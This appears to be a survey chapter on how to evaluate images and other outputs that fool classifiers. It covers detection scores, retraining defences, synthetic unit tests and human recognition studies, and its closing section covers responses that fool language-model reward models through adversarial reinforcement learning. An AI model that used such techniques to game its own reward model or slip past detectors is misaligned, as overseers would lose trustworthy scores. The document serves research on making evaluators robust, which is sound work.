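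Maximum confidence detects exploits poorly because the search raised it directly. In an example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, which uses a vision transformer and a ResNet-50, a cut-off of 38% confidence lets 95% of real photographs through. The median SPOOF image scored at least 98% on networks of these two types, so it would pass easily. Static also passes if the search is long enough. On ResNet-50, its median confidence rose above the cut-off only in the extended runs. Flagging unusually high confidence instead doesn't help, because half of the photographs that AlexNet classifies correctly score above 86.7%.

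Energy is slightly more promising. The two definitions give ln p_max = o_max − E, so confidence depends only on how far the top logit is above the others. Suppose one of 1,000 classes has a logit of 20 and the rest have 5. The confidence is 99.97% and the energy is 20. With logits of 10 and −5, the confidence is the same but the energy is only 10. A search can therefore raise confidence by pushing the target's logit up, which also raises energy, or by pushing the other logits down, which doesn't. Energy could catch exploits of the second kind. Nguyen and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues report confidences but not logits, so it is unclear which kind is more common.

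Even on ordinary photographs, energy is better than confidence with some networks and worse with others. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared the two scores on NINCO, a set of 5,879 photographs that they checked one by one to confirm that none showed an ImageNet object. With a vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, confidence wrongly accepted 52% of the photographs on average and energy 37%. With a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet alone, the figures were 65% and 89%.

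### Retraining the whole network

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether a classifier can learn to reject exploits. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Train a network on the n original classes and evolve CPPN images against it.
2. Put a sample of these images, half from the first generation of each run and half from the last, into a new class n + 1.
3. Train a new network on the enlarged dataset.
4. Evolve images against the new network, aiming for the original classes.

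On MNIST they repeated this until they had fifteen networks. The first fooling class had 6,000 training images, and each round added 1,000 more, until the class made up about a quarter of the training set. The retraining didn't help. The median confidence of newly evolved images was 73% for the fourth network and 76% for the seventh, but above 97% for all the others, including the last. The error rate on real digits stayed close to 1%.

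On ImageNet, a single round of retraining cut median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, while the error rate on real photographs stayed at 42.6%. The fooling class had 9,000 training images, about seven times as many as a normal class. Without this imbalance, retraining did not prevent fooling. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that CPPN images are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits, which are simple strokes on a plain background.

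The search against the retrained network used only about 2,000 queries per class. A larger budget greatly raised an ordinary AlexNet's confidence in static, so the 11.7% from this short search doesn't show that a longer one would fail.

This retrained network put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images in the fooling class because it had learned the look of CPPN images in general. With only 70 images, the true rate could be anywhere from about 53% to 75%, but even 53% is far too high for a detector of exploits. A yes-or-no detector ties on any pair in which it flags both pictures, so even if the network flagged every exploit and no photographs, its AUROC for exploits against Picbreeder images would be 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68.

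This also helps explain why confidence fell so far, since a CPPN search against this network has to find a CPPN image that doesn't look like one. The experiment provides no evidence about static, because every image in the fooling class and the new search came from a CPPN.

### Retraining only the last layer

Gupta and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with three classifiers and three kinds of search. They added a 1,001st class with 10,000 training images from the corresponding attack and retrained only the final layer. Accuracy on real photographs recovered within ten passes through the data. The table gives the median confidence of evolved images before and after retraining.

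| Search | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, original settings | 90.81% → 83.97% | 51.62% → 60.05% | 79.48% → 75.42% |
| Direct, extended | 99.91% → 99.72% | 79.51% → 2.60% | 99.49% → 99.95% |
| SPOOF | 96.85% → 97.24% | 98.02% → 99.72% | 99.61% → 99.99% |

Only the directly encoded attack on ResNet-50 collapsed. Its mean confidence was still 16%, well above the median, so some classes remained easy to attack. The results of the other direct and CPPN attacks changed little with the same number of queries as before. SPOOF had 150,000 queries per class after retraining, up from 50,000, so retraining delayed the attack but didn't stop it. SPOOF also had to change 30% to 40% more pixels than before on AlexNet and ResNet-50, but fewer on ViT-B/16.

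The CPPN attack on AlexNet is the closest comparison with 2015. It used the same search budget, and the fooling class was again seven or eight times the size of a normal class. Yet retraining lowered the median by 76 percentage points in 2015 and by 7 in 2025.

The most likely reason is how much of the network could change. Retraining the last layer only adds a new weighted sum of existing features, which the network learned in order to tell 1,000 kinds of object apart. The search then succeeds if it finds a picture whose features give the target class a higher sum than the fooling class. Training the whole network can also create new features that respond specifically to CPPN patterns. Frozen features are sometimes enough, as with ResNet-50, perhaps because that network already represents static very differently from photographs.

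The choice of training images may also matter, since the 2015 fooling class included the search's starting images too. Retraining one network both ways on the same images would separate these explanations.

Gupta and colleagues report that the retrained classifiers performed well on validation images, but most new searches still succeeded. High accuracy on exploits from the same source as the training examples, such as the 99% reached by the CLIPMasterPrints detector, is therefore weak evidence that a detector will recognise exploits from the next search.

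### Synthetic unit tests

The 17 synthetic tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues are a quick way to find out which artifacts a detector misses. Each test has 400 images in the sizes and file formats of real ImageNet pictures. Several resemble a kind of exploit:

- Three tests consist of static. The values are uniform, Gaussian, or either fully on or fully off.
- Black, white, grey and single-colour images resemble the background of a SPOOF image.
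- Stripe images have between 4 and 20 bands of random colours, much like a simple CPPN picture.
- Smooth noise is uniform static after a strong blur, stretched back to full contrast.
- Another test shuffles the pixels of a real photograph, which keeps its colours and destroys everything else.

The next table shows the percentage of images that each of three scores wrongly accepted, with the cut-off again set to pass 95% of real photographs. ConvNeXt-B and BiT are both convolutional networks pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet.

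| Synthetic image | ConvNeXt-B, confidence | ConvNeXt-B, energy | ConvNeXt-B, Mahalanobis | BiT, confidence | BiT, energy | BiT, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Horizontal stripes | 13.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 9.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Smooth noise | 2.2 | 5.2 | 0 | 41.5 | 65.2 | 0 |
| Gaussian static | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 48.2 | 33.8 | 0 |
| On-or-off static | 0 | 0 | 42.5 | 51.7 | 32.0 | 0 |
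| Shuffled photograph | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 81.0 | 72.0 | 0 |

On ConvNeXt-B, Mahalanobis distance misses black images and much of the on-or-off static, while the two scores based on logits do well. On BiT, Mahalanobis distance detects all the noise, and the other two scores accept about a third or more of each kind. On a smaller ConvNeXt, energy accepts 60% of the on-or-off static and confidence only 1%. Because a score's blind spots vary with the network, each combination of score and network has to be tested.

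Success on photographs doesn't predict success on the unit tests. Mahalanobis distance and two related scores were among the best on NINCO with some networks, but on at least 21 of 26 networks each failed several unit tests, meaning its error was above the 10% limit. A simpler score, the cosine of the angle between a picture's features and the nearest class average, failed several tests on only 7 networks.

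Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend counting failures instead of averaging error rates. A detector that accepts every black image and rejects everything else would average only 5.9% error over the 17 tests.

Passing a test on these images is a minimum requirement for a detector, because no search selected them. A detector based on a pretrained vision transformer's maximum confidence rejected every black image, but SPOOF starts from a black canvas and still reaches near-certain confidence on ViT-B/16.

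Müller and Hein used these tests to check their normalised Mahalanobis distance. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) introduced a newer benchmark with more kinds of synthetic image. It is built from 3.1 million pictures taken by an industrial sorting machine and includes 25 synthetic kinds with 500 images each. It groups the other unfamiliar images by how much they differ from the training classes, from closely related foods to unrelated photographs, and keeps a separate set of six kinds for tuning. Krumpl and colleagues tested 22 scores and concluded that reliable detection remains unsolved even for images far from the training data.

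*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) suggests that detectors may benefit from differences between image collections. It tested 21 scores on a large vision transformer. The best score on plant photographs from another source wrongly accepted 1.2% of them, while the best on 655 unfamiliar pictures from ImageNet's validation set, a different score, wrongly accepted 65%. The 655 pictures may show harder subjects, but detectors that partly recognise where a picture came from would produce the same gap. The counterpart for evolved exploits is a detector that recognises the encoding.

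### Testing on unfamiliar encodings and searches

A useful test therefore has to include exploits whose style the detector has never seen, and harmless pictures whose style it has:

1. Split the exploits by evolutionary run, not by image. Champions from one MAP-Elites run often descend from one another, and a random split would put near-copies in both the training and test sets.
2. Hold out a whole encoding. Train on CPPN images and static, for instance, and test on SPOOF images, then rotate until each encoding has been the unfamiliar one.
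3. Hold out a whole search method as well. Nguyen and colleagues also made fooling images by gradient ascent, starting from the average ImageNet picture with a little noise, and these look different from both kinds of evolved image. SPOOF started from random pixels is useful here too, because it produces static like the direct encoding's but by a different search.
4. Include plausible pictures that are not exploits, such as photographs and recognisable Picbreeder images, along with unselected controls from every encoding.
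5. Choose the detector's settings on kinds of picture that don't appear in the test.
6. Report the AUROC separately for every pairing of a kind of exploit with a kind of comparison picture.

Invented results for a detector trained on CPPN exploits and photographs show why the last step matters:

| Exploits | Against photographs | Against unselected controls | Against Picbreeder images |
|---|---|---|---|
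| CPPN, new runs | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Static, held out | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Despite the 0.99, the detector barely separates selected CPPN images from unselected ones (0.55). It has mostly learned to recognise the encoding. It also usually scores a recognisable Picbreeder image as more suspicious than static that fools the classifier (0.30). Reporting only the average of all six values, 0.62, would hide both problems.

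The Hanley–McNeil formula for standard errors assumes that every picture is independent, but a thousand related champions from one run provide much less information than a thousand champions from separate runs. Resampling whole runs and recalculating the AUROC each time gives a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty.

All of this applies only to exploits from searches that had no access to the detector. A search that can query a detector may adapt to it, because the detector's output becomes another score to optimise. In the retraining experiments, for example, the new searches queried a classifier that included the fooling class. If a detector's score influences which candidates survive, it no longer provides independent evidence about them, so a second detector should stay out of the search. When the search method or its budget changes, the test requires new exploits.

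## Running a human recognition study

Only a study with human subjects can establish whether people see in an exploit what the evaluator's label names. The result depends heavily on the question the subjects answer and the labels they choose from. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested people on evolved fooling images and concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly reliable guide to the machine's labels. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the same data, ran five more experiments, and concluded that agreement between people and the machine is weak and comes largely from educated guesses.

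Researchers who make fooling images often judge them by eye instead of running a recognition study. Gupta and colleagues call SPOOF images unrecognisable, but they report only confidence, success rate, changed pixels, queries and running time. Nguyen and colleagues also had no human data when they wrote that evolution can produce images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes".

### Free naming or forced choice

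In free naming, subjects see a picture without any labels and write down what it shows. This test is the closest to what people ordinarily mean by recognition, and lucky guesses are rare with 1,000 possible classes. But scoring takes judgement, because someone has to decide, for example, whether "net" counts as "chain-link fence".

Free naming can also miss partial knowledge. *Can you hear me now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2020) argues from experiments with adversarial speech that people often can't report everything they perceive, so an insensitive task underestimates their overlap with machines. Mooney images, which reduce a picture to pure black and white, are a visual example. People often can't recognise them at first and have to rely on prior knowledge (*MooneyMaker*, 2026). A label can supply that knowledge, so an exploit that nobody names may still look right to people who have read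 its label.

In a forced-choice task, subjects pick a label from a list. Scoring is automatic and the task detects weaker effects, but people can succeed by elimination. Zhou and Firestone give the example of an orange-yellow blob, which people might call a bagel instead of a pinwheel because bagels have that colour. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found that people's choices can respond even to changes that hardly affect a photograph's appearance. A forced-choice score above chance therefore shows that the picture carries some information about the label, which is a much weaker result than recognition.

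### Zhou and Firestone's experiments

Zhou and Firestone recruited 200 online subjects for each of their experiments on evolved images. They told subjects that a machine names what is in a picture and sometimes gives surprising answers, then asked them to guess its answer. The main set of pictures was 48 CPPN images from Nguyen and colleagues.

In the first experiment, subjects chose between the machine's label and a random label from the other 47 images. The second replaced the random label with the machine's second choice, such as "pretzel" for a golden blob that AlexNet called a bagel. In the third, subjects saw all 48 labels at once. In a variant of the third, they were asked "What is this?" with no mention of the machine.

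Another experiment used eight static images from the direct encoding. Subjects saw one label at a time with five photographs of that class, and picked the best match from the eight images. In the table, the first column of results gives the average human-machine agreement, which Dujmović and colleagues calculated for every experiment. The last two columns give the shares of subjects and images with above-chance agreement, as counted by Zhou and Firestone.

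| Task | Mean agreement | Chance | Subjects above chance | Images above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's label or a random one | 74.18% | 50% | 98% | 94% |
| Machine's first or second choice | 61.59% | 50% | 91% | 71% |
| 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 10.12% | 2.08% | 88% | 79% |
| 48 labels, "What is this?" | 9.96% | 2.08% | 90% | 81% |
| Eight static images, match one to a label | 28.97% | 12.5% | 81% | 100% |

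The wording of the question made almost no difference with 48 labels. It could still matter in other tasks, because guessing what misled a machine is different from saying what a picture looks like. "What is this?" is the better question for deciding whether an exploit is plausible.

Most surprisingly, subjects chose the machine's label more often than any other for six of the eight static images. Zhou and Firestone mention that a very close look reveals a small object in each image, often near the centre. If so, selection had added a faint regularity that a compressor could easily miss.

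Agreement on the static images also rose over the eight trials, which Zhou and Firestone interpret as a practice effect. Elimination could also explain the rise, because all eight images were visible on every trial and subjects who felt sure about a few could rule those out for later labels. Showing different images on each trial would separate the two explanations.

Zhou and Firestone think it unlikely that people could easily identify the classes without some idea of the available labels, and they don't claim that their subjects recognised the images spontaneously. A cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. A classifier has to pick a label, so its answers can't show this difference, and neither could the subjects' answers.

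### What the percentages count

The "98% of subjects" figure counts everyone who scored above chance, however slightly, so it does not show near-perfect agreement. With 48 labels, a subject who guesses would match the machine on one image on average. Zhou and Firestone counted every subject with two or more matches, plus half of those with exactly one.

Dujmović and colleagues worked out how blindfolded subjects would do under this rule. The number of matches in 48 random guesses follows a binomial distribution with a probability of 1/48 per guess:

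- 36.4% of subjects would have no match;
- 37.2% would have exactly one;
- 26.4% would have two or more.

The rule would count 26.4% + 37.2%/2 = 45% of subjects guessing at random as agreeing with the machine. The actual figures, 88% and 90%, are far higher. But none of the 335 subjects in the two 48-label experiments matched the machine on half or more of the images, and the average subject matched it on about five of the 48.

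The blog post *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019) applied a stricter rule to the two-label experiment, counting a subject or image only if the whole 95% confidence interval was above chance. Under this rule, 81.2% of subjects and 85.4% of images passed. A subject needs at least 32 matches out of 48 to pass, and one guessing at random would reach that only about 1.5% of the time. The 81.2% is therefore strong evidence of some agreement, even though it is lower than 98%.

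Firestone, who reviewed the critique under his own name, defended the original count by arguing that if 95% of dieters lose some weight, the diet can't be completely ineffective, even if the average loss is small. He saw the count as a reply to the description of the images as totally unrecognisable, and quoted Nguyen as agreeing that the phrase might have been an overstatement. Dujmović and colleagues replied that Nguyen's paper had claimed only that such images are possible. They also objected to phrases like "surprisingly universal agreement", which suggest that the degree of agreement is high.

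Both statistics are valid, but neither shows which exploits people can recognise. That requires measuring agreement for each image, and it varied widely. One CPPN image of a chain-link fence looks like a chain-link fence, while agreement on 21 of the 48 images was no better than chance in the 48-label task. The machine's label was the most popular human answer for only a quarter of the images, but it was among the five most popular for 63%, compared with 10.4% expected by chance. This suggests that people could often narrow an image down to a group of labels but not to a single one.

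The number of images also limits how far a result generalises. Zhou and Firestone's 95% confidence interval for the 74% is 72.9% to 75.5%, which is narrow because many people took part, but it doesn't account for how the result would vary with a new set of images. If agreement varied between images with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points (an invented figure), the average over 48 images would have a margin of about ±6 points, however many people saw each one.

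### Correcting for chance

An agreement of 28.97% among eight options may be better or worse than 74.18% between two. The usual correction is

(agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. For three of the tasks it gives:

- two labels: (0.7418 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.48;
- 48 labels: (0.1012 − 0.0208) / 0.9792 = 0.08;
- eight static images: (0.2897 − 0.125) / 0.875 = 0.19.

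At face value, people agree with the machine more than twice as well on static as they do on CPPN patterns with 48 labels, but less than half as well as they do on the same CPPN patterns with two labels. The two CPPN figures come from identical images and similar subjects, so the correction evidently hasn't removed the effect of the task.

The formula assumes that people either know the answer or guess evenly among all the options. Partial knowledge violates this assumption. Suppose that on 54% of trials, a subject can narrow the 48 labels down to six that include the machine's, and guesses among those six. On the other trials, the subject guesses at random among all 48.

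If a subject can narrow the choice to a shortlist of six labels that includes the machine's label on 54% of trials, and guesses on the rest, agreement with all 48 labels on screen is 0.54 × 1/6 + 0.46 × 1/48 = 10.0%. With two labels on screen, the wrong one is chosen at random and is on the shortlist only 5 times in 47, so the subject picks the machine's label on 94.7% of the shortlisted trials. Agreement is then 0.54 × 0.947 + 0.46 × 0.5 = 74.1%. After correcting for chance, the score is 0.08 with 48 labels and 0.48 with two, even though the subject knows the same amount in both tasks.

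The values 54% and six are fitted to the two results, so the match doesn't prove that people work this way. It does show that the two results are compatible and that neither is the true level of agreement. The static task differs further because subjects matched images to a label instead of labels to an image, saw example photographs, and could eliminate images as they went. Corrected scores are comparable only between groups of pictures tested with the same task, number of options and way of choosing the wrong answers.

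### Choosing the wrong answers

If people agree with the machine because they pick the best label from a shortlist, adding wrong labels that also resemble the image should remove most of the agreement. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with ten of the 48 images and four labels per image. One group of 100 subjects saw the machine's label with three random labels from the original set. Another 100 saw it with three labels the researchers chose for sharing a visible feature with the image. For a glowing orange curve that the machine called a volcano, the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp.

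Agreement was 49.8% with random labels and 28.5% with competitive ones, where chance is 25%. Corrected for chance, the scores are 0.33 and 0.05. The shortlist model predicts roughly the same pattern, at about 57% and 25%. The classifier had assigned more than 99% confidence to its label with all 999 alternatives available.

Firestone objected that this is close to double-dipping, because the researchers share human vision with their participants and picked labels that looked right to them, then found that other people agreed. He also noted that 28.5% is still significantly above chance, and that Zhou and Firestone's second experiment had already shown agreement falling with a closer alternative. Dujmović and colleagues accepted that the result doesn't predict agreement with all 1,000 labels. They maintained that the fall from 49.8% shows that people can't identify a single class in images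 that the classifier labels with near certainty.

That conclusion seems right for these ten images, but a low score against hand-picked labels can't show that an exploit looks nothing like its class. Some people might choose a hand-picked label such as "lighter" even for a fairly good drawing of a volcano. Random labels, by contrast, can make a vague patch of colour look recognisable. A study that reports scores with both kinds of labels gives readers a range.

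The wording of labels also matters. One of the ten ImageNet labels in a later experiment was "lesser panda", and Firestone suspected that many subjects didn't know the animal. ImageNet also calls it a red panda, and the image had a red patch in the middle. Dujmović and colleagues replied that subjects did no better than chance on several images with familiar labels, including "stopwatch" and "soccer ball", and that choosing "red panda" because of a red patch would be the kind of guess they had in mind. Both points are reasonable, and plain, familiar labels avoid the problem of subjects not knowing what a label means.

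An unselected control image from the same encoding, shown with the same labels, gives a better baseline than chance (1 divided by the number of options). Suppose people choose "volcano" from four labels for 40% of exploits and 32% of their controls. The exploits beat the 25% chance rate by 15 points, but only 8 of those points are due to selection. The other 7 come from the popularity of the label or the general look of CPPN images.

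### Choosing the images

Zhou and Firestone used images that Nguyen and colleagues had displayed in their paper. They didn't pick images that would suit their own hypothesis, but images chosen for publication aren't necessarily typical of an evolutionary run.

Dujmović and colleagues showed how much the choice of images can matter. They had 100 people pick the most and least typical of five evolved images for each of ten classes. New subjects then labelled either the ten most typical or the ten least typical images, choosing each time between the classifier's label and three random wrong ones. The classifier was equally confident about both sets, but human agreement with it was far above the 25% chance level for the most typical images and significantly below it for the least typical. In an earlier version of the experiment, changing the "tile roof" image lowered agreement from 75% to about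 17%.

The gap between best and worst partly results from the experiment's design, because people had sorted the images by how typical they looked. Firestone noted that Zhou and Firestone had already predicted a mixture of decipherable and undecipherable images. The experiment does rule out the idea that class alone determines whether people and classifiers agree. An exploit's class and score therefore can't replace a test of the individual image.

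The next experiment compared all four kinds of evolved image from the 2014 study. Each of 198 subjects saw ten CPPN and ten static images from each of the two datasets and chose from ten labels, so chance agreement was 10%. Agreement averaged 26% for images evolved against ImageNet classifiers. For images evolved against digit classifiers, it was 13.5% for CPPN and 10.4% for static. Overall, agreement was higher for CPPN images than for static ones. The digit images may offer fewer clues because they have no colour.

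Dujmović and colleagues attribute the small excess for CPPN digit patterns partly to a preference for certain answers, since subjects chose "0" on 16.8% of those trials. Such a preference can distort the result for a single image, but it can't raise the average, because each digit was the machine's label for exactly one of the ten images. Someone who always answered "0" would still match the machine's label 10% of the time. The 13.5% average agreement therefore reflects a real but very small effect.

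Dujmović and colleagues generated new static images to find ImageNet exploits that people can't decipher at all. They started from independent random pixels and used gradient descent to alter them until AlexNet or ResNet-18 was more than 99% confident in a target class. Subjects saw three of these images with five photographs of the class and picked the image that best matched the photographs. Agreement with the network was at the chance level of one third, and it wasn't significantly higher for any single image.

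Evolutionary search produced the static that people matched above chance in Zhou and Firestone's study. Gradient descent can raise a score with tiny coordinated changes to many pixels, while a long evolutionary search replaces pixel values and may build up a faint shape. This could explain the different results, but it is untested because the experiments also differed in their tasks and images. Firestone suggested that human eyes can't resolve the relevant detail in the gradient-made static. Dujmović and colleagues doubt that eyesight explains the disagreement in general, because one algorithm produced both readable and unreadable CPPN images.

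Their last experiment used images that transfer between networks. From 10,000 evolved images, they chose 20 that at least nine of ten networks put in the same class, with a median confidence of 92.6%. People chose the networks' label more often than chance when the wrong labels were random, and slightly less often than chance when they were competitive. The competitive labels were based on names that 20 other people had given the same images, so they were close to the most popular human answers, which made a low score likely. The first author had also removed images that depicted their class. Even so, the result shows that people may not prefer a label even when nearly all the networks agree on it.

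### Later studies of images made with models

Feather and colleagues ran a larger study of whether people can recognise model metamers, which are images or sounds that reproduce a network's response to a photograph or speech recording. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises the study, in which people sorted visual metamers into 16 classes and identified spoken words in auditory metamers from a list of 793. Accuracy on both tasks fell to near chance for metamers from the networks' late stages. Changing the models made the metamers more recognisable, but a gap between people and models remained.

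People's answers for a metamer can be checked against a correct answer, the class of the original photograph, but their answers for an evolved exploit can only be compared with the evaluator's label. Low agreement with that label may mean that people see nothing or that they consistently see something else. The full distribution of human answers distinguishes the two cases.

*LAION-C* (2025) also used 16 classes, with distorted photographs. Nineteen people sat in a dark room at a fixed distance from the screen. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had two more seconds to click on an icon, and they earned a bonus for good performance. Online studies reach more people but can't fix the viewing distance or screen, which matters when the images are static with faint detail.

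*MAME* (2025) tests whether people can tell two images apart. It generates new versions of a reference image during the experiment and adjusts them according to which differences people notice. People were less sensitive to changes in a network's low-level features than to changes in its high-level ones. The method could show whether an edit to an exploit is visible, but not whether the exploit looks like its class.

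### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model could label thousands of exploits cheaply, and there is some evidence for using one. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compared the errors of people and models on systematically distorted photographs. Vision-language models matched human errors more consistently across mild and severe distortions than other kinds of model did. This result may not carry over to exploits, because most exploits, unlike distorted photographs, don't contain objects.

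The main danger is that a judge will see things people don't. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) tested two models on famous illusions and on control images that don't produce the illusion in people. For several figures, including the Kanizsa shapes and the Fraser spiral, the models gave the illusion answer to the controls as well. They seem to have recognised the type of figure and repeated the usual answer for it. Similarly, a judge might repeat AlexNet's mistake and call a CPPN pattern a baseball because it has learned to associate red stitching with baseballs.

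*Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (2026) raises the related concern that models answer from language instead of the image, and tests whether a model's answer changes when the arrangement that looks like a face is gone. The equivalent test for exploits is to show the judge a scrambled copy. If the judge still gives the evaluator's label, the answer doesn't depend on the arrangement.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly is no substitute for human data. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (Mehmood, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' judgements of contrast, colourfulness and preference with people's. No model matched people on all three, and high self-consistency didn't guarantee agreement. Earle and colleagues warn that the models in their rebuilt Picbreeder sometimes mixed up the positions of images or misdescribed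 them when they had too much to track. This is a reason to show a judge one picture at a time.

Statistical tests can check whether a model is good enough to replace a person on a given task. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed one that needs only a modest set of human-labelled examples, but the same people have to label all of them. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement:

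1. Draw a random sample of items, with repeats allowed.
2. For each item, draw a fixed number of human labels.
3. Make a second panel by replacing one human label per item with the model's.
4. Repeat this many times and compare the agreement within the two kinds of panel.

The test supports using the model if the mixed panels agree as well as the human ones, to within a margin set in advance. About 100 items are often enough. But if the items are all static, people will hardly agree with one another, and even a judge that answers at random would barely lower the agreement. So the test set needs both exploits that people can recognise and exploits that they can't.

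A passing result applies only to the set-up that was tested. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What the Image Shows*, asked thirteen vision-language models whether phrases in 200 sentences were literal or figurative. Adding an image that matched the phrase's meaning changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding one that showed the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. Agreement with people stayed the same in all three conditions. Every model showed the effect, though it was smaller in the seven that passed the alternative annotator test. A change to the prompt or the accompanying images therefore calls for a new check against human labels.

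### A recommended protocol

The following design separates recognition from elimination and can be run online. The numbers are reasonable starting points.

1. **Sample the exploits at random.** Take at least 100 from several independent evolutionary runs, and choose them before anyone has looked at them. Add an unselected control for each exploit, along with photographs that the evaluator labels with similar confidence and some recognisable Picbreeder images.
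2. **Start with free naming.** Show one picture at a time and ask "What is this, if anything?" Allow "nothing" as an answer, and don't mention a machine. About 30 people per picture give a standard error of at most 9 percentage points.
3. **Score the names blind.** Write down in advance which names count for each class. Two scorers should then apply the list without seeing the pictures or knowing which group they come from.
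4. **Run forced choice with new people.** Use four familiar labels and ask "What is this?" again. Give half of the subjects random wrong labels and the other half competitive ones, which a third group has suggested from the pictures. Use the same four labels for an exploit and its control, but show any one person only one of the two.
5. **Keep the display constant.** Show every picture at the size the evaluator received, for the same length of time. Leave out example photographs, because they invite people to match colours.
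6. **Exclude careless subjects by their answers to clear photographs.** *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) discarded descriptions that were too unlike other people's. That may suit photographs of scenes, but with exploits it would remove the very disagreement the study is meant to measure.
7. **Report agreement for each image.** Give the mean, the chance level, the control baseline and the distribution over images. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling evolutionary runs and people.
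8. **Set the threshold for "plausible" in advance.** One option is that at least half of the subjects name the class freely. Report exploits that pass only with labels as a separate group.
9. **Use a model judge only for the remainder of the batch.** Test it first on the pictures that people have labelled, including the controls, and repeat the test for every new encoding. The judge should be unrelated to the evaluator and play no part in the search.

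## Applying the measures to text and molecules

Search can exploit evaluators of text and molecules, not just image classifiers. A reward model may score a useless answer highly, and a property predictor may do the same for a molecule that no chemist could make. The questions about regularity, resemblance to real data and human judgement still apply, but most of the measures need to be replaced.

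| Images | Text | Molecules and proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed file size | Compressed length, repeated phrases | Repeated fragments or motifs |
| Frequency spectrum | None | None |
| Distance to the nearest photographs | Similarity to real answers | Similarity to training compounds |
| Density model | Perplexity | Likelihood under a model of known molecules |
| Second classifier | Second reward model | Control model trained on other data |
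| Human recognition | A reader who can check the answer | Synthesis planning, a chemist's review, a laboratory test |

Computing a spectrum requires values that can be meaningfully added and averaged. Language models store text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token's number is an arbitrary label, so renumbering the vocabulary would change the spectrum without changing the text. Molecules pose a further problem because their atoms have no fixed order.

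Compressed length works for text if the exploits and controls are about equally long, because longer texts usually compress better. It works badly for small molecules, which chemists often write as SMILES strings that list the atoms in order along the bonds. A gzip file has 18 bytes of overhead, which is more than half the length of a 30-character string. One molecule can also have several SMILES strings (CCO and OCC both mean ethanol), so counting repeated fragments is safer.

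Proteins are chains built from 20 kinds of amino acid. *Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models* (2026) distinguishes degenerate sequences that loop a short motif from those with long runs of a single amino acid. *RosettaSearch* (Kshirsagar, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that catches both kinds by flagging any protein in which more than 5% of the 6-mers, the overlapping stretches of six amino acids, are repeats. A protein of 100 amino acids has 95 6-mers, so a single stretch of ten amino acids that occurs twice is enough to flag it, because the second copy contains five repeated 6-mers. The test would also flag some natural proteins, such as silk fibroin, which consists largely of one repeated six-unit motif.

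### Perplexity, worked by hand

A language model gives each token a probability based on the prompt and the tokens before it. For a response of N tokens,

perplexity = 2^B, where B = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(tᵢ | prompt, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

B is the average number of bits per token, the counterpart of bits per dimension for images. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

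Here are three invented responses of 40 tokens each, scored by a model with a vocabulary of 65,536 (2¹⁶) tokens:

- A good answer costs 3 bits per token on average.
- A four-token phrase occurs ten times. The first copy costs 16 bits and the second 4. By then the pattern is predictable, and the other eight copies cost 1 bit each.
- Uniformly random tokens cost at least 16 bits each on average. That is the cost if the model gives every token the same probability, and any other set of probabilities does worse on random tokens.

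| Response | Total bits | Bits per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated phrase | 28 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Good answer | 120 | 3 | 8 |
| Random tokens | at least 640 | at least 16 | at least 65,536 |

A filter that rejects text with a perplexity above 100 removes the random tokens but accepts the repeated phrase. With the limit lowered to 5, the filter also rejects the good answer but still accepts the phrase. Density models for images have the same bias towards simple inputs.

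A two-sided limit on perplexity, as in the typicality test for images, would catch both bad responses, but not a fluent answer with a wrong fact. If one wrong token in the good answer has a surprisal of 7 bits instead of 1, the answer's perplexity rises only from 8 to 8.9.

Averaging can also hide gibberish. Twenty random tokens in the middle of 400 ordinary ones raise the perplexity of the whole text from 8 to about 12, a level that many good answers exceed. Computing perplexity over a sliding window of 20 tokens would reveal it.

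Computing perplexity both with and without the prompt helps identify responses that merely copy it. Such a response looks like ordinary text on its own but is highly predictable given the prompt. The perplexity should come from a different model than the one that wrote the exploits, because training that model to produce them made them more probable. Perplexities from models with different vocabularies aren't directly comparable, so dividing the total bits by the number of characters is better.

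### Responses that fool reward models

The most detailed evidence on reward models comes from reinforcement learning, not evolution. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Like evolution, this search needs only scores from the evaluator, but it uses gradients to update the language model.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write responses that a target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores poorly. They attacked three leading reward models and found a different weakness in each. To check that the responses were bad, they paired each with another response that the target had scored lower. Four people, who didn't know which method had produced which response, compared 50 pairs per method. Two language models also judged pairs from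 128 prompts. The table shows how often each judge preferred the response that the target had scored lower.

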